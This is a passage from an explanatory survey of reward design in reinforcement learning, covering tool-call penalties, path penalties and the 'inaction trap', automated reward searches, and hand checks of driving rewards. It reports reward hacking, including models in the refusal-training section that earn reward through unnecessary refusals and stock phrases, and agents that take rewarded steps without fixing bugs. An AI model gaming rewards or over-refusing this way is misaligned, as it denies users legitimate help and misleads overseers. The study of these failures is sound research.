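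Leaving out the division did not solve the problem either. In a separate tool-calling test, a small model trained without it never learned the required output format, while ordinary GRPO reached 76% and separate normalisation reached 81%.

### Penalties for tool calls

A tool call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by enough to cover its cost. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) states this as a threshold for a model that can either answer directly or use a tool first. If the gain in accuracy from every tool is below

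cost of a call/(1 + η)

then answering directly has the higher expected reward. Here 1 + η is the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer. With η = 0 and a cost of 0.1, a tool has to raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Below that, group-relative training gives direct answers a positive average score, and the model drifts away from its tools.

Tool use can collapse even without a penalty. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained models that reason about images. Under standard training, the models almost stopped using their tools, while their accuracy improved. With a bonus for successful tool use, every attempt eventually included a tool call, but accuracy reached only 59.9%, compared with 58.1% for a model trained without tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found a likely reason. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers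 that used a tool increased the calls that corrected mistakes, but it also increased the calls that caused them. The flat bonus mainly changed how often the model called its tool and had little effect on whether it called the tool at the right time.

Some designers therefore vary the penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reduces it on tasks where the model is still often wrong, which fits the lower limit for hard tasks calculated above. A moderate penalty improved performance, but an overly large one reduced accuracy. *Diversity Over Frequency* also describes allowing N calls without penalty and subtracting 1 for each further call, which makes the penalty min(N − n, 0) for n calls.

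*Act Wisely* (2026) keeps accuracy and tool use as separate training signals, because in a summed reward the differences in accuracy outweigh the small differences in efficiency. It reports a redundant tool call rate of 2%, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. This is the largest reduction among these studies, but it was measured on only one model, by the people who trained it.

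### Penalising the path and rewarding the outcome

Some penalties concern how an agent reaches its result. An agent that phones a bank to settle a customer's dispute may finish faster by calling outside business hours or skipping an identity check. *RLVP: Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome* (Li and Shi, July 2026) studies how to train agents to follow rules against such shortcuts.

They write the reward of an attempt as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is a score for the path and β is its weight. The variance of the rewards within a group, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

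Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether attempts with better paths also tend to have better outcomes. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, O is the same throughout the group, so its variance and the covariance are both 0. Only β²Var(Φ) remains. A path score can therefore teach the agent something in such a group, but only if the attempts differ in Φ. (Li and Shi say that the advantage equals the variance. More exactly, the variance is the average of the squared advantages before the division.)

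In their method, a program checks every action against fixed rules. It gives −λ for a violation, such as deleting files, and +β for meeting a requirement, such as completing an identity check. Each amount applies only to that action's tokens. The program normalises the path and outcome signals separately before combining them.

For example, suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and one of the successful ones deletes files, for a penalty of 0.1. If the program adds the penalty to the outcome before normalising, that attempt still scores +0.84, so training makes the deletion more likely. If it normalises the two signals separately, the outcome scores +1 and the violation −2.65. This also cancels out the size of the penalty. Multiplying every penalty and credit by ten would change nothing, so the designer has to set the balance through the weight given to each signal.

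Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent issues real shell commands. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times with each reward:

| Result | Path penalty and outcome | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent committed far fewer violations without becoming passive. The difference in success rate is well within the variation between runs. But both agents failed about nine times in ten, so the test can't show whether the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success rate. In simpler simulated tasks, which agents could solve, the method kept success high and brought violations close to zero.

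Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls for customers. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

### The inaction trap

A penalty by itself teaches an agent to do nothing, since an agent that takes no actions breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. The same incentive leads a robot to fall over early to escape a step penalty. Group-relative training makes the trap worse on hard tasks. When every attempt fails, the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them, so the attempt that did the least may get the best score. A smaller penalty does not help in that case, because dividing by the spread of the group's scores scales it back up.

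They propose four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command. A penalty for "unproductive steps" invites the agent to take no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
- Make sure the agent sometimes takes the compliant action during training, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose a target that it can't fake.

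The clearest evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving, where a program checks each step of a proof. With only a penalty for invalid steps, the success rate collapsed to almost zero in all three training runs. Three reward schemes without penalties avoided this collapse in every run. Adding a credit for progress to the penalty prevented the collapse in one run but left the other two near zero, so the third rule doesn't reliably prevent it.

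Poorly chosen rules can also cause the trap. In a simulated airline service desk, Li and Shi used general rules, such as requiring confirmation before a risky call. The agent learned to avoid those calls altogether, and its performance collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules that matched the airline's actual procedures did not cause this harm, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

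### Rewards that teach a model to refuse

Refusing is the language-model version of doing nothing, and a model can learn to overuse it if refusals pay too well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One of their reward functions was deliberately unequal:

| Type of question | Refuse | Answer | Difference |
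|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the model assigns probability 0 to a question being ambiguous and probability q to it being dangerous. Refusing has the higher expected reward when 6q > 3(1 − q), or q > 1/3. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 36% of the questions were dangerous, so a model that couldn't distinguish dangerous questions from safe ones would get a slightly higher expected reward by refusing every question.

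The same reward function subtracted 0.01 per word. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, refusing reduces the penalty by 0.9, and the threshold falls from 33% to 23%. The length penalty makes the model refuse more often, even though it looks unrelated to safety.

Yao and colleagues used a larger model to check the trained models' responses for unnecessary refusals, stock phrases and other ways of earning reward without doing the task. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did this in 42.6% of its responses, and in 48.1% when the data included ambiguous questions. The largest, with 32 billion, did it in 18.3%. Even so, the judge rated the largest model's response worse than its response before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases.

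A second reward function added a reward for using words from a reference answer. It reduced the smallest model's rate from 42.6% to 25.5%, and the largest model's from 18.3% to 11.9%. The new rewards for refusing and answering raised the threshold only from 33% to 36%, so they can explain little of the reduction. The improvement probably came from the reward for matching words, which is worth up to 3, because a model loses most of it by refusing a harmless question.

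A third version also rewarded mentions of objects in the image, which a program detected by matching words. The rates rose again at every model size, to 27.7% for the smallest. All these results come from one family of models, and an automated judge scored them, so human ratings might give different percentages.

Unequal rewards can be the right choice. If answering a dangerous question does nine times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the designer should want the model to refuse whenever the chance that a question is dangerous is above 10%. The ratio of the two reward differences sets that threshold, so she should calculate it before training, with the length penalty included.

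### Rewarding steps or only outcomes

The main argument for rewarding individual steps is that outcome rewards waste attempts. In multi-stage file-handling tasks, Li and Shi found that an agent trained with outcome rewards learned nothing from 65% of training rounds, because every attempt in them had failed. Discarding groups of attempts that all failed and drawing new ones, as DAPO does, reduced this share only to 54% and required 5.6 times as many attempts. Rewarding each verified step reduced it to 8%.

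Step rewards also helped in theorem proving, where the program gave a reward whenever the number of statements left to prove fell. Over five runs of each method, the smaller of two models reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds with step rewards and 7.0 with outcome rewards. With the larger model, three of the five outcome-only runs broke down, while every run with step rewards succeeded. Step rewards improved speed and reliability but not final success, which was the same in the outcome-only runs that did not break down. An earlier single run had suggested a speed-up of 2.4 times, but the result reversed when Li and Shi repeated it.

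This benefit depends on the agent making some partial progress. For real software bugs, a natural step reward is the share of failing tests that now pass. Two-thirds of the bugs that Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so the step reward was the same as the outcome reward. On the rest, a model with 30 billion parameters passed none of the tests in 156 attempts, so the step reward was always 0. A designer can check for this before training by running the agent a few times and seeing whether the step rewards differ.

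Potential-based shaping does not solve the problem if the program adds up each attempt's rewards. Without discounting, and with a final potential of 0, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt in a group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. A step reward helps only if it gives some failed attempts more than others, or applies only to the tokens of the step that earned it. The designer then has to check its size, as with any other subgoal reward.

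The case against step rewards is strongest when another model judges the steps. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a copy of the agent acting as judge. The judge caught every violation but raised some false alarms. Violations fell to 0.38 per episode with the rule but stayed at about 0.94 with the judge, and the agent never completed the task with the judge. Even with the rule, the agent's average success was only 0.33 and varied widely between runs.

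Adding up the step scores creates another problem. Li and Shi cite a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues, *Stop Summation*, for the finding that summed scores from a learned judge often make training collapse. For example, two good steps that score 0.9 each total 1.8. Adding a poor step that scores 0.2 raises the total to 2.0, so the agent gains by padding its answer. Cheng and colleagues propose using the minimum score instead, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the agent adds the poor step. But a single safe step that scores 0.9 has the same minimum as the two good steps, so the agent still needs an outcome reward to make it finish the task.

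Even when step rewards are accurate, an agent can learn to take the rewarded steps without completing the task. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, giving it credit for running tests and making edits. By the end of the two training runs, the agent was running tests about 8 and 13 times per episode and repeating failed commands less often, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

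## Why automatic reward tuning is hard

A designer can work out by hand that the parcel robot's step penalty must be below 0.8 because she knows both routes and their lengths in steps, but nobody can list all the routes open to a humanoid robot. A computer can instead try many reward sizes, train an agent with each and keep the one that works best. Such searches find useful rewards, but they take a lot of computation and can easily choose bad ones.

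### One search inside another

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, describe the problem as two nested searches. The designer fixes the form of the reward, usually a weighted sum of terms such as speed and distance, and leaves the weights w open. The outer search proposes values for w. The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with those weights and returns a policy. The outer search then scores the policy on a separate task measure F and proposes new weights. Its aim is to find the w that maximises

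F(Train(w))

where Train(w) is the policy that training produces. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of programs that do this with language models, the idea goes back to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009. They separated the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which its designer judges it, and they found good rewards by trying every one on a list.

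For the parcel robot, w could be the step penalty c alone, and F could be the share of episodes in which the robot delivers a scanned parcel.

### No slope to follow

Many search methods change a number slightly, check whether the score improves, and continue in the better direction. Suppose the outer search starts at c = 1.5 and training always finds the optimal policy. The robot never scans, so F is 0, as it is at 1.4 and 1.6. The search has no basis for choosing a direction until c falls below 0.8, where F jumps to 1. A finer measure would not help, because the robot behaves the same way at all three penalties. The textbook grid had similar flat stretches and jumps.

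Dierkes and colleagues mapped how reward weights and training settings together affect success in LunarLander, a simulation in which a probe has to land on a platform. They paired each of three reward weights with each of three settings of the training program. For each pair, they tested every combination of 100 weight values and 100 setting values ten times, for a total of 100,000 training runs. Some of the regions where training succeeded had sharp edges, and some weight values failed at every setting tested. For the weight on distance to the platform, the successful region was not convex, so a straight line between two good combinations can pass through bad ones. A search that moves in small steps can get stuck on one side of those bad combinations.

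### Every trial is a training run

In another task, a robot arm wipes dirt off a table, and the reward has seven weights. Ten values for each weight would give ten million combinations, but the search was limited to the equivalent of 80 full training runs and took about 120 hours.

Dierkes and colleagues used a program called DEHB to try more candidates with the same amount of computation. It trains many candidates for a ninth of the usual number of steps, trains the promising ones for a third, and gives only the best of those a full run. This can eliminate a reward that looks poor early in training but would have turned out to be the best one later.

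Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied this problem with a simulated robot arm and three candidate rewards. They copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and compared how well the copies did the task. While the agent was weak, either the ranking was unstable or a reward for small signs of progress ranked first. Later in training, a reward closer to the actual task consistently ranked first.

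They therefore tried starting with the progress reward and switching to the task reward. The table shows averages over eight runs:

| Schedule | Peak success | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The timing of the switch is one more number to tune. For two sets of candidate rewards written by a language model, the short warm-up raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 and from 0.211 to 0.639. A schedule chosen with separate runs did better still in both cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that no fixed schedule is best everywhere and warn that results varied widely between runs.

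### Rewards that suit only one training program

The inner search has its own settings, such as the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates. A reward that works well with some settings may work badly with others.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function is four numbers, one for each combination. The researchers chose each number from nine values and dropped combinations that obviously reward the wrong behaviour, which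 left 5,196 reward functions.

They trained ten agents with each reward function using Q-learning, ranked the reward functions by the task measure, and repeated this with different settings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two settings gave the same ranking, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated:

| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
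| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so we should expect some disagreement in the first three rows. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, yet the rankings still had little in common. Chance differences between runs also lower these figures, especially if many of the reward functions are about equally good. In a further comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

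Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfit* if it does better than another reward function under the algorithm and settings used to choose it, but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. A designer who changes the algorithm or settings may therefore have to tune the reward again, even if the task is the same.

One answer is to tune the reward weights and the training settings together. Dierkes and colleagues compared this with tuning either one alone, using the same total budget. Two of their tasks, with the learning algorithm SAC, gave these median results (the most that the arm could score was 142):

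| What the search tuned | Distance walked by a humanoid | Dirt wiped by the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward weights | 5,284 | 108 |
| Training settings | 4,881 | 132 |
| Training settings, with random reward weights | 5,913 | 134 |
| Both | 6,033 | 136 |

The humanoid gained more from tuning the weights alone and the arm from tuning the settings alone, so a designer can't know beforehand which to tune. Tuning both worked best in these two tasks, but in two simpler tasks it generally did no better than tuning just one.

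In the fourth row, the program drew new reward weights at random for each trial and kept the best combination found. It came within about 2% of the full search, so the outer search could learn little from its earlier trials.

### Luck in training

Two training runs with the same reward can end with different policies because the agent explores at random and a neural network starts from random values. Programmers set this randomness with a number called a *seed*.

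Suppose the parcel robot learns to scan in 90% of training runs with a penalty of 0.6 and in 80% with a penalty of 0.7. If the outer search gives each penalty three runs, 0.6 scores higher only 38% of the time. The two tie 47% of the time, and 0.7 scores higher 15% of the time. The search would need about 100 runs of each penalty for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

The more candidates a search compares, the more luck affects which one it picks. If 40 rewards each have a 50% chance of success per run, and each is tested in three runs, the chance that at least one succeeds in all three is over 99%. The search would pick a reward with a perfect record and estimate its success rate at 100%, twice the true rate.

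A result from Booth and colleagues shows the effect. From their 107 reward functions, they picked out one that scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and only 107 with A2C. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but just over half as large as it first seemed.

The usual protection is to retest the winner with new seeds. Dierkes and colleagues ran each candidate three times during the search, tested the winner with ten new runs, and repeated the whole search five times. They also tried a task measure that subtracted the standard deviation of the agent's scores from their average. For the humanoid trained with SAC, this reduced the variation in scores from 12% of the average to 1% without lowering the average.

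### How people tune rewards by hand

The same difficulties affect people who tune rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In a separate study, they gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the world with food and water. They describe the participants as experts, though 12 were master's students or undergraduates.

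Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. All but one participant added rewards beyond the task measure, although every available algorithm could learn without them. The right policy was optimal under 83% of the final reward functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants had submitted a reward function that was wrong for at least one layout.

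One reward function gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the order of the states looks reasonable. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 on every step. If it leaves for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty again.

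Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Adding up the rewards along a few trajectories would have exposed the error.

Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The 68% may be somewhat high, because a rejected reward needed to do better with only one of the three algorithms, and each score was an average of only ten runs.

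### What is easy and what is provably hard

Tuning is easy if the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each state and has one complete target policy, because a linear program can then find suitable rewards without training the agent. If she would accept any of several policies, the problem can become hard even when she knows the environment perfectly.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) studies a designer who wants to change an existing reward as little as possible so that the agent avoids certain actions in certain states. Any policy that avoids them is acceptable. Each acceptable policy has its own set of linear conditions, but with three acceptable actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion such policies.

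The paper proves that even a rough answer is hard to find. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose optimal value (the cost of the best change) is at most ξ from problems whose optimal value is larger than

ξ × √((|S| × |A|)^(1−p))

With |S| × |A| = 10,000 and p = 0.1, the factor after ξ is about 63, and it grows with the size of the problem. Unless all NP problems have efficient solutions, no efficient method can always get within this factor of the lowest cost.

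*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) proves a related result for a designer who can add bonuses up to a total budget B and wants the agent's best response to serve her own goal as well as possible. This is NP-hard even in a shallow tree, where an episode passes through only a few states and never returns to one. An example shows why. Suppose the parcel robot starts in one of three rooms at random. In each room, a bonus would make it take the intended path:

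| Room | Bonus needed | Benefit to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 8 |

With a budget of 10, the designer gets the most benefit, 16, by choosing rooms B and C. If she began with room A, which has the highest benefit per unit of bonus, she would not have enough left for either of the others. This is the *knapsack problem*, a standard hard problem of choosing items under a weight limit. Three rooms give 8 combinations to check, but 50 rooms give about 10¹⁵.

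Chance makes this problem difficult. If the robot's moves in a tree have certain outcomes, every policy leads from the start to a single end point, so the designer only has to compare at most |S| end points. For trees with chance outcomes, the paper gives an algorithm called STAR that does at least as well as the best plan with budget B, if it can use a budget of up to B + ε|S|. Its running time grows with the cube of B/ε, so halving ε makes it take eight times as long.

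Both hardness results show that a perfect simulator would not make tuning easy in general. But they are about the worst case, so the reward for a typical robot may not be hard to tune.

### Evolving the weights or following a gradient

Evolutionary methods don't need a slope. They train agents with different reward weights, keep the weights that score best, and randomly vary them for the next round. Faust, Francis and Mehta used this approach in 2019 to tune the weights of existing reward terms. Dierkes and colleagues cite their finding that tuning the reward alone could work better and more efficiently than tuning the training settings. But evolutionary methods also struggle when small changes in the weights don't change the score. If the parcel robot's penalty is 1.5, changing it by 0.1 still gives a score of 0, so the search moves at random until the penalty happens to fall below 0.8.

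Gradient-based methods compute a gradient from updates during training instead of from the finished policy. They update the agent slightly, calculate how a small change in the reward weights would have changed the result of that update, and adjust the weights accordingly. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used gradients to learn an additional reward alongside the policy.

Suppose the parcel robot chooses between its two routes at random and takes the scanning route with probability

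p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a number that training adjusts. The intended path returns 10 − 8c and the shortcut 6 − 3c, so the slope of the expected return with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(4 − 5c). Let the robot start at p = 0.5 and add this slope to θ once. At c = 1.5, p falls to 29%, and at c = 1.4 it falls only to 32%. The outer search can now see that a lower penalty is better, although full training would end with no scans in both cases.

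This works only while the robot still tries both routes. If p has already fallen to 1%, one update leaves it at about 0.97% with either penalty. The method can also choose weights that improve the next update but don't lead to the best final policy. And unlike evolution, it needs access to the inner workings of the training program.

### Language models that write rewards

Evolution and gradients usually tune a reward whose terms somebody has already chosen. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model write the whole reward function as computer code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes its steps:

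1. The model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, and writes several reward functions.
2. The program trains an agent with each one.
3. It keeps the reward whose agent scored highest on the task.
4. It tells the model how each term of that reward changed during training, and the model writes new versions.

In one run, which trained a robot arm to press a button, the best of eight rewards in a single round led to an 89% success rate and the worst to 0%. A language model can guess a sensible reward without a gradient, but the program still has to train an agent to find out which guess was good.

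Many later systems change one part of this loop:

| System | Main difference from Eureka |
|---|---|
| REvolve | Evolves several separate groups of rewards by varying and combining them |
| RF-Agent | Keeps earlier rewards in a tree and can return to any of them |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers to comparisons of trajectories |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and trains with it only if it ranks successful trajectories above failed ones |
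| RDA | Has a model that can read images judge the trained agent instead of using the benchmark's score |

Each group of researchers had tested its system with its own language model, training program and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared Eureka and these five under the same conditions on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Each search trained 40 agents, except CARD's, which trained four.

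REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on humanoid robots. Otherwise, no system consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect given that it had much less training.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices, such as showing the language model the environment's source code or keeping a larger population of rewards. They added each choice to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on nine tasks with five runs each. Only four clearly helped:

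- keeping the version of the agent from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the score
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

With 30 comparisons, about one choice would appear to help by chance alone, so even this short list may be slightly too long.

Later rounds of the search brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusted their coefficients. They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. On ten robot-arm tasks, this distance fell clearly from the first round to the last in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. A smaller distance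 was also not associated with a better agent, so a search can improve the agent without getting closer to the benchmark's reward.

On seven of ten tasks, it also made no difference whether Eureka tried its 16 candidate rewards all at once or one after another. On the three harder tasks, a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback from earlier rounds helped there.

Finally, the researchers tried 24 variations of RDA on four tasks, which amounts to a third search around the first two searches. The best variation and a version of it that ranked candidates by the benchmark's reward took the top two places in the overall comparison, and kept them when the researchers left out those four tasks.

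The study covers only robot control, and one language model wrote all the rewards. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Anthropic's models and ran the competing systems itself.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

An outer search over rewards optimizes the task measure, just as training optimizes the reward. If some policy scores well on that measure without doing what the designer wants, a search that tries many rewards has many chances to find it.

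For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent completed its task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. For a humanoid that had to walk or crawl, most of the searches ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward. Of 67 learned policies, 9 scored above 75% on that reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling. To check that the benchmark's reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the learned ones.

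In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

The ratings came from two people who knew the purpose of the study, so they are weak evidence of what people in general find natural. But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible, so other raters would probably agree about the humanoid clips.

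Replacing the score with a judge that watches the agent creates other problems. In the same study, the image-reading model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The researchers conclude that the judge is least reliable at distinguishing good policies from very good ones. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the benchmark score, however, rather than in the judge's ratings.

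*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge to get a particular style of movement, for example a four-legged robot's trot. The program stores every reward it has tried in a tree, together with a video model's comments on the resulting behaviour. A language model then selects which earlier reward to revise and how. Over seven tasks, a panel of other video models rated the resulting behaviour 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best competing method.

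People preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a much smaller advantage. The panel also gave a rival's trot 3.94 out of 5, although its accuracy was 0% based on measurements of its speed and footfalls. Designers who rely on a video judge should therefore also measure what they can, such as which feet touch the ground together.

Removing the record of earlier trials reduced ROOT's average accuracy on three tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video comments as well reduced it to 2%. The reported spread covers only repeated tests of one selected policy per task. Because searches depend so much on luck, confirming these large differences would require repeated searches.

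### Asking the designer instead

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* finds the weights without training any agents. It describes each trajectory by a list of measurements x, such as the number of steps and whether the robot scanned the parcel, and assumes the designer ranks trajectories by a weighted sum w · x. A program generates pairs of trajectories, and the designer picks the one she prefers from each pair. Each choice rules out the weights that would have ranked the pair the other way. The program selects each pair so that it splits the region of remaining weights through the middle.

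For the parcel robot, the question is how many extra steps a scan is worth. Suppose the designer would accept up to 8, and the program knows only that the answer is between 0 and 20:

| Would she accept this many extra steps for a scan? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 to 10 |
| 7.5 | Yes | 7.5 to 10 |
| 8.75 | No | 7.5 to 8.75 |
| 8.125 | No | 7.5 to 8.125 |

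If a scanned delivery earns 4 more than an unscanned one, the step penalty should be between 0.49 and 0.53. The robot then scans in its usual corridor, where scanning takes five extra steps, and skips the scan where it would take more than about eight, as the designer wants.

With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ depends on the size of the starting range, the required precision and n. Seven weights therefore need far fewer questions than the ten million combinations in a full grid.

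The method depends on correct answers. If the designer mistakenly said yes to the question about 10 steps and answered the rest correctly, the range would shrink to between 10 and 10.625, and the penalty would be about 0.39. Each question covers only weights that fit all the earlier answers, so no later answer would contradict the mistake and reveal it.

The paper contains no experiments. Its weights specify which trajectories the designer prefers, but she has to train an agent to find out whether it can learn from them.

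## Checking the reward before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function with arithmetic alone. The quickest check takes a few minutes with pen and paper. A more thorough one uses a computer to solve a small version of the task. Neither check trains an agent, so luck in training can't affect the result.

### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

The designer starts by writing down five trajectories: the intended path, a shortcut, doing nothing, repeating the same actions in a loop, and ending the episode early. She ranks them by preference, adds up the rewards along each one, and compares her ranking with the ranking by total reward.

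Suppose the parcel robot starts in its usual corridor and has 100 steps. Its reward is 10 for delivering a scanned parcel, 6 for delivering an unscanned one and −5 for calling staff. Each step subtracts 0.1, and each scan adds a bonus of 0.25. As before, the scanner takes one step to reset.

| Designer's order | Trajectory | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan, then deliver | 8 | 9.45 |
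| 2 | Deliver unscanned | 3 | 5.70 |
| 3 | Call staff at once | 1 | −5.10 |
| 4 | Scan repeatedly until time runs out | 100 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Wait until time runs out | 100 | −10.00 |

The returns put nine of the ten possible pairs in the order the designer wants. The exception is that scanning repeatedly earns more than calling staff. This makes no difference on an ordinary trip, because delivering earns more than either. But if a trolley blocks the way to the office, the robot can't deliver, and it earns more by scanning repeatedly than by calling staff.

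*Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* describes the general problem. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is out of reach, it goes to C, the worst of the three. The designer should therefore check the whole ranking, not only which trajectory comes first.

She can correct the order of this pair by raising the reward for calling staff from −5 to 3. The return for calling staff is then 2.9, and all five trajectories are in the right order.

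### Crashing or staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this check to published rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They examined ten papers closely, and nine had reward functions that allowed the calculation. For each of the nine, they estimated the return when the car reaches its destination, when it drives well but crashes halfway, and when it stays parked.

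Staying parked is clearly better than crashing, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.) Five of the nine gave these returns:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| The same, with a penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
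| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first row, the car earns 1 for every metre of progress, so half of a one-kilometre drive earns 500. Getting up to speed adds 3. Wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002, and leaving the lane in the crash subtracts another 2. The penalty in the second row is much larger, but that car also earns 60 every tenth of a second while driving at 60 km/h.

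These returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall picture. (In the last row, they print −515.71 for the crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the rest of their calculation.)

The same kind of comparison can reveal a flaw in a reward that seems to measure success directly. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of its route that it completes. A car that always stops halfway then receives the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. But Knox and colleagues would rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

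### How much risk a reward accepts

The last two reward functions in the table give the crash a lower return than staying parked, but they can still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, let p be the share of drives that arrive safely, while the rest crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

p × (return for arriving) + (1 − p) × (return for crashing) = return for staying parked

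For the intersection, p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. The car should therefore drive even if it crashes on 16% of its trips, which is one crash every 0.11 km on a route only about 20 metres long.

The strictest of the nine reward functions was the one for driving through a crowd, and it allowed a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 km.

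The designer can also use the equation to choose a penalty. In the simulated town, arriving earns 1,003 and staying parked earns 0. To rule out driving that crashes more than once every 2,000 km, the designer has to set the return for a crash to about −2 million.

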